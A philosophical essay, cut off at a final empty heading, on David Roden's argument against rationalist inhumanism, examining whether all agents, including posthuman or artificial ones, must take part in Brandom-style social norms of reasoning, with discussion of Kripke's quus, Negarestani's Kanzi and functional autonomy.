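# David Roden against rationalist inhumanism: must every agent answer to reasons?

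## What the rationalists claim about agents, and what Roden denies

Rationalist inhumanism, which Kersten (2023) prefers to call "inhuman rationalism", holds that the thing worth keeping in humanity is the capacity to reason under shared norms, and that reason may rework or discard everything else, including the human body. Its main defenders are the philosophers Reza Negarestani and Ray Brassier. The British philosopher David Roden, author of *Posthuman Life* (2014), agrees that the body is dispensable but disputes the importance they give to reasoning under shared norms.

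Roden's own position is speculative posthumanism. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) claims only that descendants of present-day humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. Descent need not be biological. An artificial intelligence, a synthetic organism or an uploaded mind would count as a descendant, because Roden traces descent through the wide human, the system of interdependent people, languages, legal codes, cities, machines and domesticated animals. A thing such as a mobile phone or a toothbrush belongs to the wide human for as long as it relies on the system to keep working and contributes to the system's operation. Roden uses the term disconnection for the event in which technical alteration takes a thing out of the system and it can function and replicate on its own. The thing then becomes posthuman, and its descendants count as posthuman too.

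Roden's definition is deliberately thin, and he lists no traits that posthumans must have. He writes "alteration" where others write "enhancement", since a route out of humanity might remove a capacity as well as add one. The Borg of *Star Trek*, for example, are formidable as a collective, yet each member has lost the power to reflect and act for itself. But the definition does need some notion of an agent. A toothbrush lost at sea has also stopped serving the wide human, but it isn't posthuman, because it can't act on its own account. Roden therefore treats posthumans as agents of some kind, and the dispute is about what being an agent requires. If only a participant in the exchange of reasons can be an agent, then anything that disconnects will resemble humans in at least that respect.

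### Meaning as a place in a game

The rationalist case begins with a theory of meaning. Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher of the mid-twentieth century, held that an utterance means what it does because of the rules for using it, much as a chess bishop is a bishop because of how it may move. Roden explains how these rules work in *On Reason and Spectral Machines* (2017). A speaker enters the language game by saying "this is red" in front of something red. The remark comes from a reliable disposition acquired through training, not from reasoning. The speaker may then infer "this is coloured". The speaker leaves the game by doing something other than talking, such as stopping the car at a red light.

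A trained parrot could manage the first step by squawking "red" at every red card without a mistake. But the parrot does not infer "coloured" from "red" or recognise that "red" rules out "green", so on this account it reports nothing, however accurate it is. Robert Brandom, the American philosopher who has developed Sellars's ideas into the most elaborate theory, describes genuine reports as "noninferentially elicited but inferentially articulated".

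The set-up resembles a computer program, which Roden thinks is part of its appeal to materialists such as Brassier. The table of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, lists what the machine does in each condition. For example, if it is in state q0 and reads a 0, it writes a 1, moves right and goes into state q2. People producing words by rule seem no more mysterious than that. But the table determines what the machine *will* do, while a rule of inference determines what a speaker may or must do, and it still holds when speakers break it, as they often do. So the theory needs someone for whom breaking a rule counts as a mistake.

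In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom describes conversation as scorekeeping. Each participant tracks what the others have committed themselves to by speaking and what they are entitled to say, and each new assertion changes the score. Brandom calls these commitments and entitlements "deontic statuses" because they concern obligation and permission. Roden gives the example of watching a masked figure in a red costume climb a skyscraper. You are entitled to say that Spiderman is climbing the building. But if you don't know that Spiderman is Peter Parker, you aren't entitled to say that Peter Parker is climbing it until a reliable authority tells you who is behind the mask. A friend who already knows will keep a different score, and can conclude from your words that Peter Parker is climbing the building. What "Spiderman" contributes to a claim therefore depends on what each speaker already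 accepts. On this view, understanding people means tracking their commitments and entitlements.

For Brandom, a belief or intention is a status in the game of giving and asking for reasons, rather than a sentence stored in the head, and only a creature with a language can have one. He calls creatures sapient if they can assess reasons and answer to them. Merely sentient creatures respond to their surroundings, often very well, without assessing anything.

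An obvious objection is that people successfully explain frogs and robots by their beliefs and desires all the time. Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, developed this into a theory. If predicting a thing's behaviour requires attributing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its nature and surroundings, then it has them, and there is no further question about whether it really does. Brandom agrees that talk of beliefs serves to make behaviour intelligible, but thinks Dennett's account is incomplete, because attributing a belief is itself a thought about something. If a frog snaps at a fly and its thought about the fly comes from an interpreter, the interpreter's thought about the frog must also come from somewhere. If it comes from a second interpreter, the same problem arises again. If every thought depended on an interpreter in this way, nobody would ever really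 attribute anything, and the frog would have no thoughts either. Brandom concludes that some beings must have thoughts about things in their own right. He calls this original intentionality, "intentionality" being the standard word for a thought's being about something.

The regress establishes less than the rationalists need. It shows that if anyone has thoughts, some interpreters have thoughts of their own, but not that having them requires a language or a community. A philosopher who believes that brains get their contents from biology could accept every step.

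Roden takes the missing link from Donald Davidson's essay "Thought and Talk", which he considers one of the clearest arguments on the point. To believe that there is a cat behind the wall is to hold it true that there is. Davidson argues that holding something true means grasping that one might be mistaken, which requires the concept of belief. One exercises that concept by crediting others with true or false beliefs about the same cat, and this takes a shared language. He supports this with the example of a dog that knows its master is home. If the master is Mr Smith, the president of the bank, does the dog know that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is home? Without speech, nobody has any idea how to settle this. The example is good evidence that language sharpens thoughts, but it is weaker as proof that the dog has no beliefs. A dog can run to the door for the wrong person,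 and Davidson would need a further argument to show that this isn't a mistaken belief merely because the dog has no concept of a mistake. Brandom agrees with Davidson that beliefs require language.

### What Brassier and Negarestani add

Brassier takes neuroscience seriously but thinks it cannot completely replace our picture of ourselves as agents who respond to reasons. Roden reports his argument in *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom* (2019). It draws on Sellars, who used the phrase "manifest image" for the framework in which people understand themselves as persons who reflect and respond to reasons. Such persons live in what he called the space of reasons, the domain in which people justify and challenge claims and actions and assess them as correct or incorrect. Future scientists might well discard large parts of the manifest image, for instance by replacing first-person descriptions of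 consciousness with a cognitive theory. But replacing a concept with a better one is a correction, and correction requires a rational agent who finds the old claim wrong for some reason and gives it up. If scientists abandoned the idea of such an agent, they could no longer present their new concepts as improvements.

Brassier builds an account of freedom from the same ideas. He holds that a free system is part of the causal order, not a sovereign self whose acts have no causes. It follows rules, but it can also put those rules into words and change them, which alters what it does next. Roden notes that Brassier expects pattern-following mechanisms to be enough for this, without any miracle, but doubts that Brassier has explained how mechanisms come to follow norms.

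Brassier's argument looks strong as a claim about inquiry, since it is hard to see how anybody could produce evidence that no creature responds to evidence. But the argument applies only to inquirers. Something might act effectively in the world for a long time without ever correcting a theory, and the argument gives no reason to deny that such a thing is an agent.

In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, Negarestani (2014) applies the idea to humanity itself. He distinguishes sapience from sentience by what a creature can do, not by what it consists of. Only a sapient creature can acknowledge a law rather than merely fall under it. He accepts that the two shade into each other and that science may explain how one grew out of the other, but he does not extend the vocabulary of responsibility and entitlement to creatures that only respond to stimuli.

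Negarestani then treats "human" as the name of a commitment. Anyone who makes an assertion takes on whatever follows from it, and has to drop or repair whatever turns out not to fit. The inferences are non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion that the old information supported, so nobody can tell at the start where a commitment will lead. The commitment to being human may therefore require us to revise any feature we now count as human. Negarestani holds that only reason can assess reason, so nothing outside it can protect a favourite trait from revision. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, Negarestani (2014) borrows Michel Foucault's image of a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. He calls the washing away and redrawing of the face inhumanism, and presents it as humanism taken to its conclusion.

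In the second essay, Negarestani also allows machines to be rational agents. Rational agency, he writes, is "not personal, individual, or necessarily biological". He bases this on the claim that one can break reasoning down into simpler abilities, none of which is itself reasoning, and then rebuild it from them. He calls this the automation of discursive practices and offers it as a philosophical conception of artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do whatever humans can do intellectually. He asserts that such a breakdown is possible but does not carry one out in the essay.

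Negarestani attempts this in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), where he imagines building a mind in stages and asks what each stage needs. Le (2019) follows the construction closely in *Spirit in the Crypt*, a long review that argues against the book. The construction starts with an automaton that has sensors and a few built-in preferences. Placed in the opening scene of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the automaton registers a fuzzy grey item emerging from behind another fuzzy item and approaching a black pattern. It has a rudimentary sense of place and succession, but no concept of a monkey or of itself. Negarestani then gives the automaton, now called Kanzi, a device for making sounds and puts it with two machines that can already talk. Their reports supply labels for what Kanzi senses. They also contradict Kanzi, so it has to separate how things seem from how they are. Later stages break its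 sounds into symbols that it can recombine, then link the symbols by inference, as in Sellars's game, so that calling a thing red permits calling it coloured and rules out calling it green.

From this Negarestani concludes that any mind needs a community and a public language, and that an artificial general intelligence should "functionally converge on the conditions and capacities necessary" for human thought and action. This convergence leaves out much of what people are like, including contingent traits such as taste. In a discussion with his editor, Mackay, at the book's New York launch in November 2018, Negarestani asked why such a machine would want to make coffee that tastes good to humans. The human and the machine share the task of getting beyond the forms of experience they started with.

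Kanzi's education is a useful account of how a newcomer could join a community of reasoners, but it has gaps as a proof about all minds. Kanzi's companions can already talk, so the account does not explain where the first talkers came from, which is the difficulty Roden presses hardest. Showing that one route works also does not rule out others. Negarestani holds that Kanzi must model its private awareness on a public language before it can distinguish how things seem from how they are. But a solitary machine's predictions can also fail, and it is not obvious why it could never learn the same distinction from those failures.

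Negarestani stated the view most recently in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, a polemic published in the online magazine Triple Ampersand in December 2025. In it he accuses Nick Land, the philosopher of runaway capitalism and machine intelligence, of treating whatever wins as justified because it wins. Land thinks the inhuman arrives from outside and overrules human reasons, whereas Negarestani calls it "a vector inside the human, the power of revision". For Negarestani, the unknown matters only when people can turn their contact with it into claims that others can test.

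He is now more explicit about machines than he was in 2014. In Triple Ampersand he writes that the human is "not biologically owned" but is "a normative entitlement, a transferable right", which anything able to enter "the space of judgment" can in principle acquire. He also holds that anyone who recognises a machine as a rational agent has a duty to stop treating it as a tool. He says that present-day models project futures they cannot want, which suggests that he thinks none has qualified yet.

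He has also hardened the position, declaring that "Intelligence that cannot be rendered intelligible is not intelligence". His reason is that whatever claims authority over people must stay open to challenge and correction. That is a sensible demand to make of a market or a governing machine, but it settles what people should obey, not what can act. A system that nobody can question could still be an agent, even if it has no right to rule.

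### The argument that Roden rejects

Roden calls the rationalist view of the future "anthropologically bounded" posthumanism, or bounded posthumanism for short. It holds that posthumans, however odd their bodies, must meet conditions on agency that humans can discover now by reflecting on their own case. Daryl Wennemann's *Posthuman Personhood* (2013) is Roden's example. Wennemann takes agency to consist in justifying one's actions by reasons and shared norms, so posthumans will be social beings, and arguably users of language, even if they are robots. Roden reconstructs the reasoning behind this view in steps:

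1. Certain constraints on thought and agency hold for all agents.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that these constraints hold for all agents.
3. Human agents know that they are agents.
4. So human agents can correctly infer that all agents satisfy the constraints.
5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.
6. So human agents can correctly infer that posthuman agents would satisfy the constraints.

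The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise. The rationalists take the "constraints" to be those of membership in the space of reasons, which requires an agent to be able to undertake commitments in a public language and hold others to theirs. Reflection might seem able to discover this because someone who asks whether they are an agent is already making claims and looking for grounds, and so is already taking part in the practice whose rules they want to know.

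Roden grants that posthumans would be agents, since his own thesis requires it. He doesn't contest that humans know they are agents, though he doubts they know much about what their agency consists in. He denies that this self-knowledge extends to agents in general. He argues that people know from experience that they interpret one another and hold one another to account, but know little about how these practices work. Reflecting on the practices therefore cannot reveal how far other minds might differ from human ones.

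He also attacks the claim that there are universal constraints of the kind the rationalists describe. In the 2017 chapter he concludes that the theory of social norms gives no reason to suppose that posthumans would have to be speakers or members of communities. In the 2019 article he makes a stronger claim. Under unbounded posthumanism, his name for the opposing view, agency has no a priori structure at all, meaning none that can be known without investigating the world. The weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is all he needs. There may be constraints on every possible agent that nobody can yet identify, but these would not help the bounded posthumanist, who needs constraints that humans can know in advance.

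According to unbounded posthumanism, people will have to learn from experience what posthuman agents are like, if any ever exist. They might be sociable and talkative. In the 2013 essay, Roden argues against assuming that they would be incomprehensible. He denies that human understanding has a fixed essence, and so denies that it has a fixed limit. The technology that made posthumans might also produce intermediaries, such as beings able to think both in sentences and in whatever had replaced them.

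The two camps are fairly close despite their different labels. Negarestani rejects every fixed account of what humans are, and keeps only the ability to revise such accounts in response to reasons. Roden thinks Negarestani has not justified this exception, and calls his position "bounded inhumanism". The disagreement bears on important questions, including whether argument could ever change the goals of a powerful machine.

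Roden's 2017 chapter and 2019 article cite Negarestani's 2014 essays but not his 2018 book, so neither deals with Kanzi. Negarestani did reply to Roden in the book. Le reports that its second chapter rejects both Roden's disconnection thesis and the popular picture of superintelligence as radically alien. Negarestani argues that such pictures assume a machine that pursues organised goals, appraises its values and improves itself. Each of these, he argues, presupposes self-knowledge, which in turn presupposes the language and company that the alien machine was supposed to do without. This is a fair objection to anyone who imagines an alien mind as a scheming person with a larger memory. It applies to Roden only if nothing can maintain itself and pursue ends without that sort of self-knowledge, and Roden holds that something can, in an account of agents based on what he calls functional autonomy.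 His case against the rationalists begins at an earlier step, with Brandom's explanation of how a community comes to have norms.

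## Can social norms explain what an agent is?

Roden asks what Brandom's theory of meaning depends on, and leaves most of the theory unchallenged. Commitments and entitlements exist only where there are norms, so Brandom has to explain how a group of animals could come to have norms.

The animals can't have started by stating rules. Anyone who applies a stated rule can apply it wrongly, so they would need a second rule for applying the first, a third for applying the second, and so on. Brandom takes this regress from Ludwig Wittgenstein and concludes that the most basic norms must be implicit in practice. People follow them without stating them, as a cyclist balances without consulting instructions. But any stretch of behaviour fits more than one norm, which raises the question of what makes a practice follow one of them and not another. Roden calls this the norm-grounding problem.

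Brandom denies that norms are "part of the intrinsic nature of things", so he does not try to solve the problem by treating them as facts that hold whether or not anybody recognises them. Roden thinks this is wise, because it is hard to see how our evolutionary ancestors could have become aware of such facts.

### Plus and quus

A simpler idea is that a norm is just a regularity, so that to follow the rule for addition is to behave in a certain regular way. Brandom rejects this too, using an example from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. All their answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit a function that Kripke calls "quus":

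- If x and y are both below 57, then x quus y = x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y = 5.

Given 20 and 30, both functions yield 50. Given 60 and 10, plus yields 70 and quus yields 5. If the person now answers 5, they have departed from the plus rule but kept to the quus rule, and their past answers do not settle which rule they were following. A longer record would not help, because anyone can construct a function that fits a finite record but later diverges from plus. Roden, for example, defines "wuss", which works like quus except that the threshold is 58. Given 57 and 1, wuss yields 58 and quus yields 5.

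The problem extends beyond arithmetic. Roden invents the word "shmorse", which applies to horses observed before the year 30,000 and to cats not observed before then. Everything people have so far called a horse is also a shmorse.

Surely nobody would ever use quus, but that is a prediction about what people will do, and it doesn't explain what makes their answers correct, which was the question.

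One response is to consider what people are *disposed* to do as well as what they have done. Someone who has never been asked for 60 plus 10 may still be disposed to answer 70. Because dispositions cover cases that never arise, they seem to rule out quus. Brandom, again following Kripke, objects that people can break a rule but cannot act against their own dispositions. For example, a bookkeeper might tend to forget to carry the one when she works late in the afternoon. If her dispositions fix the rule she follows, then her rule changes late in the afternoon and she still follows it perfectly. The dispositional account therefore fails as a theory of norms, which has to allow her to get a sum wrong.

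C. B. Martin and John Heil answered this objection in "Rules and Powers" (1998). They treat a disposition as a real feature of a person, not as a summary of what the person would do in various circumstances. A real disposition can be blocked, as when packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking. So one person might be disposed to add and another to quadd, yet both give the same answers because something interferes with the quadder. The bookkeeper could likewise be disposed to add even when tiredness blocks that disposition.

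Roden describes this reply as "very interesting" but leaves it in a footnote. It deserves more attention, since it would restore the difference between a rule and a performance. Martin and Heil would still have to explain, without assuming that the bookkeeper is trying to add, why her tiredness counts as interference with adding and not as part of a more complicated disposition. If they can, the rule would depend on powers inside one person, and it would be unclear why that person needs a community. So their reply could save norms but not Brandom's claim that they are social.

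### The ticket-taker

Brandom's answer is that people create norms by treating one another's actions as correct or incorrect. Someone is entitled to enter a building, for example, because others take them to be entitled. If this means that others believe they are entitled, the account is circular, because Brandom set out to explain belief by means of norms. Roden also thinks any naturalist should accept that minds must have developed gradually out of things without minds. Brandom agrees that speakers "did not arise by magic" and writes that there were animals without language before them.

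So he tries to build the attitudes out of simple responses. In his example, a ticket-taker lets in people with tickets and keeps out people without them. By responding differently in the two cases, the ticket-taker divides people's possible actions into authorised and unauthorised ones. Responsibilities can arise in a similar way. A recruit who takes the Queen's shilling becomes liable to court martial if he fails in his duties.

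Anandi Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, turned the quus objection back on this account, and Dennett has made a similar complaint. Roden applies it to the ticket-taker. Suppose the ticket-taker opens the door to someone holding a ticket. This might show that ticket holders may enter, but it fits equally well with a rule that anyone may enter, or that only ticket holders born within five miles may, or even that nobody may and the ticket-taker has just broken the rule by mistake. If regular behaviour cannot determine what a speaker means, the same problem prevents it from determining what a ticket-taker permits.

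Hattiangadi gives an example closer to language. John and Emma belong to a community that does not yet have concepts. John points at something and makes the sound "that's red", and Emma later punishes him. Her punishment doesn't settle whether he has broken a commitment to say "that's not blue" or a commitment to say "that's not grue", where "grue" is a philosopher's invented word that applies to green things up to some date and to blue things afterwards. Emma could settle it if she could *think* that John had called a blue thing red, but then she would already have the kind of thought whose origin Brandom wanted to explain.

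Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, replies that this objection relies on the wrong idea of punishment. Hitting someone with a stick is an external sanction, which can be described without mentioning norms. But a community can also punish a member by forbidding them to attend the weekly festival. This is an internal sanction, which changes what the member is entitled to do without physical force. Salis thinks a system might consist entirely of internal sanctions. Members of the practice would know what John had done wrong, but an outsider could not tell from behaviour alone, because the wrong can be seen only from within the practice.

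This seems right about festivals. But a ban is a punishment only if the person was previously entitled to attend, so internal sanctions presuppose the statuses whose origin is in question. Salis accepts this and argues that the demand for an explanation in non-normative terms is a prejudice. He points out that causal explanations also rely on notions, such as necessity and disposition, that have no uncontroversial naturalistic account. That is a good reason not to dismiss norms as unreal, but it doesn't help determine whether creatures very unlike humans must have them.

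### Who does the interpreting?

Roden considers two repairs. On the first, the ticket-taker's behaviour follows a norm if people in our own speech community would properly interpret it that way, or if an ideally rational interpreter who knew all the behavioural facts would. He grants that this has some appeal, since people who study an unfamiliar society do draw on their own sense of what a social practice looks like. But Brandom was trying to explain how a community without concepts could have acquired norms by itself, with no such interpreter available. The repair is also open to Brandom's complaint against Dennett, that a theory of interpretation has to explain what an interpreter is.

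The philosopher Joseph Heath offers the second repair. In his account, one person acts expecting a certain response from another, and recognises that the other is disposed to punish some actions and reward others. If the pair settle over time into a stable pattern, there is a norm between them. Roden objects that expecting and recognising are already intentional states. Without them, the pair would resemble two pendulum clocks on the same wall, which can synchronise without expecting anything.

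Heath might say that the expectations are primitive, like those of a rat that has learned to avoid an electric shock. I think this is the most promising way to develop his proposal, but it doesn't help the rationalists. If the rat's expectation has a definite content, then some thoughts about the world came before social norms, and Brandom has the order of explanation backwards. If it doesn't, the quus problem applies to the expectation too.

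Roden thinks both repairs leave the interpreter unexplained. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) describes a first subject, whose agency social practice is supposed to explain, and a second subject, the interpreter, whom the explanation takes for granted. Roden thinks interpretationism, the general name for theories like Dennett's, is unilluminating, though he doesn't conclude that it is false. It lacks an account of what all possible interpreters have in common, so people can't use it to work out which beings could be agents.

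### Defending Brandom from inside the practice

Some of Brandom's defenders accept that the interpreter plays a part in his account but deny that this is a defect. Lauer (2009) gives the most careful version of this defence in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*. He starts with the philosopher John Haugeland's thought experiment about a community of "conformists", hominids who tend to imitate one another and to discourage anyone who behaves differently. They will settle into shared habits and enforce them, but Lauer thinks they are no closer to language than hens keeping up a pecking order. Whatever the conformists all treat as correct is correct for them, whereas everybody can be wrong about a genuine claim.

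Brandom gets closer to this by having each participant keep two records of everyone else's commitments. Suppose Zoe says that a bottle contains methanol but denies that it contains poison. Yusuf, who knows that methanol is poisonous, records that Zoe *accepts* that the bottle holds no poison, since he needs this to predict what she will do with it. He also records that she is *really* committed to its holding poison, because that follows from what she said. So from each participant's point of view, there is a difference between what people think they are committed to and what they are in fact committed to.

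An outside observer will see only people taking attitudes to one another's attitudes, and might conclude that the participants merely have the illusion of objective norms. Lauer replies that a visitor from outer space could say the same about us, and would be missing something. To find norms, the observer has to stop observing and join in, judging for themselves whether the bottle holds poison. Lauer calls this "going native". He compares the outside view to a diving platform in the middle of a swimming pool. Someone at the top can see patterns among the swimmers that are invisible from the water, but can't swim while they are up there.

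In *Constructing Commitment*, Kiesselbach (2012) also accepts a circle, and compares it to the one that gives money its value. A dollar note is valuable because many people are disposed to exchange goods for it, and its value makes it sensible for each of them to do so. The circle is harmless because it is in the market, not in the explanation. A theorist who says what the note is worth takes part in the market too. If she sincerely values it at one loaf of bread while everyone else thinks it is worth two, people will rush to trade with her. He argues that statements about what words mean work the same way, because a speaker who makes them invites others to use the words as she does.

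The comparison is helpful, but the traders already want bread and can recognise a bargain. Their wants and beliefs help explain how paper becomes valuable, so an account of where wants and beliefs come from can't start with traders like these. Kiesselbach concedes that his defence changes the project. By the end he is clarifying what people do when they talk about norms, rather than explaining how norms arise from something else.

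He also imagines a Martian who knows the location of every particle on and around Earth and can predict everything people will say. He argues that it might not know what their words mean, because its inhuman nature would probably keep it from taking part in the practices that give those words meaning. The example is meant to show that meaning doesn't reduce to physics, but it also describes a being with enormous powers of prediction that stands outside human conversation. Kiesselbach could add that the Martian must have a community of its own at home, but his defence of Brandom doesn't require this.

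Lauer's proposal has the same difficulty. "Going native" is good advice for understanding a community of speakers. If there were agents whose lives no human could join, the failure to join them would show only that humans couldn't interpret them.

### Would a history of norms help?

The blog post *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), a reply to Roden, suggests that a practice may not need to fix exactly one norm. Regular behaviour rules out many candidates, and facts about what people would do in other circumstances and how they correct one another rule out more. More than one candidate remains after each step, but at some point the norms may be definite enough for people to have thoughts with content.

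The post then turns to *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), Brandom's book on Hegel, to find a use for the remaining looseness. Brandom's model there is a judge applying existing law to a new case. Earlier decisions constrain the judge but don't dictate the answer. The judge selects a line of precedents and presents it as the gradual discovery of what the law meant all along, and later judges will do the same with this decision. On this picture, a norm doesn't need to be fully definite at the start, because it becomes more definite as people apply it.

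I find this the most attractive reply, because real laws and concepts do seem to develop this way. It also gives up the assumption that made quus so damaging, that a practice must single out one rule for every possible case. But judges can already read and argue, so the model explains how people who have norms refine them, while Hattiangadi asked how anybody came to have one. Kiesselbach, who is on Brandom's side, says that if the earlier account is viciously circular, the historical version surely is too. And if being bound by norms is a matter of degree, the line between sapient and merely sentient creatures will also be blurred, which makes it harder to insist that every agent must be sapient.

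### Bakker's objection to Negarestani

The novelist R. Scott Bakker, who also writes philosophy on his blog Three Pound Brain, criticised Negarestani's essays soon after they appeared in 2014. He doubts that people have any special insight into what reasoning is. He thinks they talk of reasons and rules because doing so works, while knowing almost nothing about the brain processes that make it work. Bakker (2015) turned to Brassier in *Reason, Bondage, Discipline Bakker on Brassier*, which opens with Robert Burton's remark about the soul: "We can understand all things by her; but what she is we cannot apprehend."

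Bakker sees a mechanical process where Negarestani sees humanity using reason to remake itself. Hickman's short notice of the criticism, *The Rise of the Machines* (2014), quotes Bakker's description of modern technological society as an "attempt to become more mechanical". Roden has similar doubts about reflection and regards Bakker as an ally. These doubts don't show that norms are an illusion, because introspection can fail to reveal how a real process works, as it does with digestion.

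### What follows if Brandom's explanation fails

Roden concludes that the theory gives no reason to expect posthumans to be speakers. His argument doesn't establish the further claim that there *could* be agents without norms, though the two are easy to confuse.

Agency might depend on norms even if nobody can explain where norms come from. People knew that fires need air long before anyone had heard of oxygen, and their inability to explain why was no evidence that a fire could burn without air. The quus problem can't show that agency is independent of norms. If it proved that there were no norms, it would prove that humans have none, and Roden doesn't want to deny that humans have social practices.

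The two cases differ, however, because people had smothered many fires. The rationalists have one clear example of a species that gives and asks for reasons, and they can't test whether agency survives when the reasons are taken away. Their confidence about *all* agents has to come from theory. If the theory can't explain what an interpreter is, that confidence is unjustified and the argument for bounded posthumanism fails, even if its conclusion happens to be true.

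A rationalist could still refuse the demand for a naturalistic explanation, as Salis does, and treat norms as basic. Negarestani would find this harder than most rationalists would, because he expects to rebuild reasoning out of simpler abilities. He therefore has little ground to object when Roden asks how norms arise from things that have none.

Roden also says that his position is "fatal" to the projects of Brassier and Negarestani, which seems too strong. Humans could go on revising themselves in the light of reasons even if other kinds of agent were possible. But the rationalists do lose the assurance that any powerful successor to humanity would do the same. To show that a successor could really act without answering to reasons, Roden needs an account of agency that doesn't mention norms.

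## Agents that do not answer to reasons

Roden replaces the rational subject with a system that has functional autonomy. In the 2019 article, he defines a system as functionally autonomous if it maintains itself and can either put things to use in its own functioning or become useful to some larger system. He calls such uses "values", but not in a moral sense. Functional autonomy comes in degrees. Learning a skill increases it, and arthritis reduces it because people who can't move freely can do less with the world around them.

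Rational autonomy is the ability to judge one's own conduct by norms shared with a community. Most adults have both kinds of autonomy, but the two don't always go together. Arthritis limits what people can do without making them less answerable for what they say, and an urban fox can live well off a city without being answerable to anyone.

On Roden's account, animals count as agents but a discarded phone doesn't, because it does nothing to stop its battery running down. Roden also allows for much stranger agents, including a superintelligent machine that interacts with nobody and a vast computer that runs on the energy of a star.

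The definition may be too broad. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and draws in the air it needs, so it seems to maintain itself by using its surroundings, yet hardly anyone would call it an agent. A pet pig raises a different problem. Roden counts it as part of the wide human in the 2018 paper, but if it escapes into the woods and looks after itself there, it seems to have disconnected. Roden can exclude it, because disconnection has to result from a technological alteration and he is interested in powerful agents. But then he is picking out the interesting cases mainly by technology and power, and very little by agency.

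Negarestani makes a related complaint in a passage of *Intelligence and Spirit* that Le quotes. He traces the "myth" of an "unbounded posthuman intelligence" to an account of mental functions so loose that a rock or a piece of Swiss cheese could have a mind. The phrase echoes Roden's term, though the sentence doesn't name him. Rocks and cheese don't maintain themselves, and Roden never claims that all agents have minds, so these examples don't count against his view. The flame is closer to a counterexample because it does maintain itself.

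Roden could take a better test for agency from the rationalists. Wolfendale, in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, describes how minds could have developed from simpler systems. Plant roots find water through hormonal feedback, without any representation of the soil. Some animals combine information from their senses into a single model of their surroundings. If the model includes the animal itself, the animal can choose between possible actions, an ability Wolfendale calls control. A fox presumably has control and a flame doesn't. Roden could make control a requirement for agency without mentioning norms, but he would then exclude anything that survives by reflexes alone.

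Wolfendale thinks reason makes skills more general. Evolution gave humans a practical sense of weight that works only in the Earth's gravity. The concept of mass, which physicists define by its inferential links to force and acceleration, works anywhere. Language thus lets people state the assumptions behind a skill and change them. This suggests a rationalist argument that doesn't depend on how anyone defines "agent": a successor powerful enough to matter would have to solve problems it wasn't built for, and so would need concepts like mass.

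The argument is serious, but it does not establish Brandom's conclusion, because generality may require inference but not a community. Something could calculate with mass and force, and replace the theory when its predictions failed, without anyone holding it to account.

Wolfendale directs the argument at "critical posthumanists" such as Donna Haraway and Rosi Braidotti, who want to dissolve the traditional oppositions between mind and body or nature and culture. He doesn't direct it at Roden, whom he mentions in two notes, once for a separate criticism of transhumanism and once to offer his own account of culture as an alternative to the wide human.

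### The wrong note

Brassier wrote "Unfree Improvisation/Compulsive Freedom" in 2013 for a collaboration with the Basque noise artist Mattin. He argues that the player's self is the greatest obstacle to free improvisation, even though improvising seems the purest case of a self doing as it pleases. In his account, the free act still follows a rule that is open to revision, but a set of interacting mechanisms, "not necessarily human", performs it. The player should act as a covert operative for these mechanisms.

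Roden likes the mechanisms but doubts that there are any rules. He points out that Brassier never says what the rules are in music, and argues that what musicians call rules are descriptions of what listeners expect. For example, the chord G7 leads listeners to expect C, largely because of the tension between its notes B and F. D-flat 7 contains the same two notes, so a jazz player can substitute it and still arrive at C. A novice who learns this learns how to shape listeners' expectations, but nothing obliges the novice to resolve either chord.

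Roden's other example is a rule of the Renaissance composer Palestrina, that a melody should follow a large leap with a step back. The music psychologist David Huron reports that melodies only tend to return to the middle of their range. For this pattern to arise, composers who followed the rule on purpose must have broken it on purpose about as often. Listeners do expect the step back, and their expectation is correct about 70 percent of the time.

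This is good evidence that composers weren't following the rule, but it can't show that the rule had no authority. Moynihan (2019), in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, a review defending Negarestani's book, makes the general point that the force of a norm doesn't depend on how often people comply with it. A teacher could mark down a student for breaking Palestrina's rule even if half the composers in Europe had broken it.

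A story about Miles Davis is a better test of the disagreement. The pianist Herbie Hancock recalled playing a note in Davis's band that he was certain was wrong, until Davis responded in a way that made it feel right. A rationalist might say Hancock came to hear the note as correct under some norm. Roden replies that Hancock can't have known the norm beforehand, or he would have heard the note as calling for Davis's response. He can't have learned it from Davis either, because learning a rule takes training and repetition, and the response was new. On Roden's account, the players simply affirmed what had happened. If there was a norm, he says, it was in their background assumption that their feelings were reliable.

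A follower of Sellars would start earlier in the story, with Hancock's certainty that the note was *wrong*. Hancock had spent years learning which notes go with which chords, under people who corrected him. Roden says that such training shapes expectations. But Davis's answer was at least as unexpected as the note, and nobody heard it as a mistake, so a wrong note can't just be a surprising one. Roden would have to add that the note felt bad. The rationalist can also deny that norms come only from prior knowledge or drill. Brandom's judge changes what the precedents mean by deciding a new case, and perhaps Davis's answer changed what Hancock's note meant in the same way.

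This example can't settle the dispute, because feelings of tension and release explain what happened about as well as an unspoken change of rule does. That is awkward for Brassier, who chose improvisation as his model of rule-governed freedom. But we can learn little from it about agents in general. Sellars's rules were rules for claims, and a melody doesn't assert anything, so it can't contradict another melody. Hancock and Davis could also both talk, so at most their performance shows that people who live under norms can act freely without consulting one, not that there could be agents who have no norms at all.

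Roden makes a stronger case with predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and tries to reduce the errors. It can revise the prediction or move the body until the prediction comes true, so perception and action are two uses of one process. He offers the theory as a promising speculation. If it is roughly right, a nervous system, whether a fox's or a pianist's, can correct itself by comparing two signals, without anyone treating the mismatch as a breach of a rule.

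Negarestani rejects purely predictive models of general intelligence. Le reports that he relies on David Hume's problem of induction, that past regularities never guarantee that the future will be similar. This makes predictions hard to *justify*, but an animal that predicts well will find food whether or not it can justify its predictions. People who give reasons haven't solved Hume's problem either.

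### Agents that can rewrite themselves

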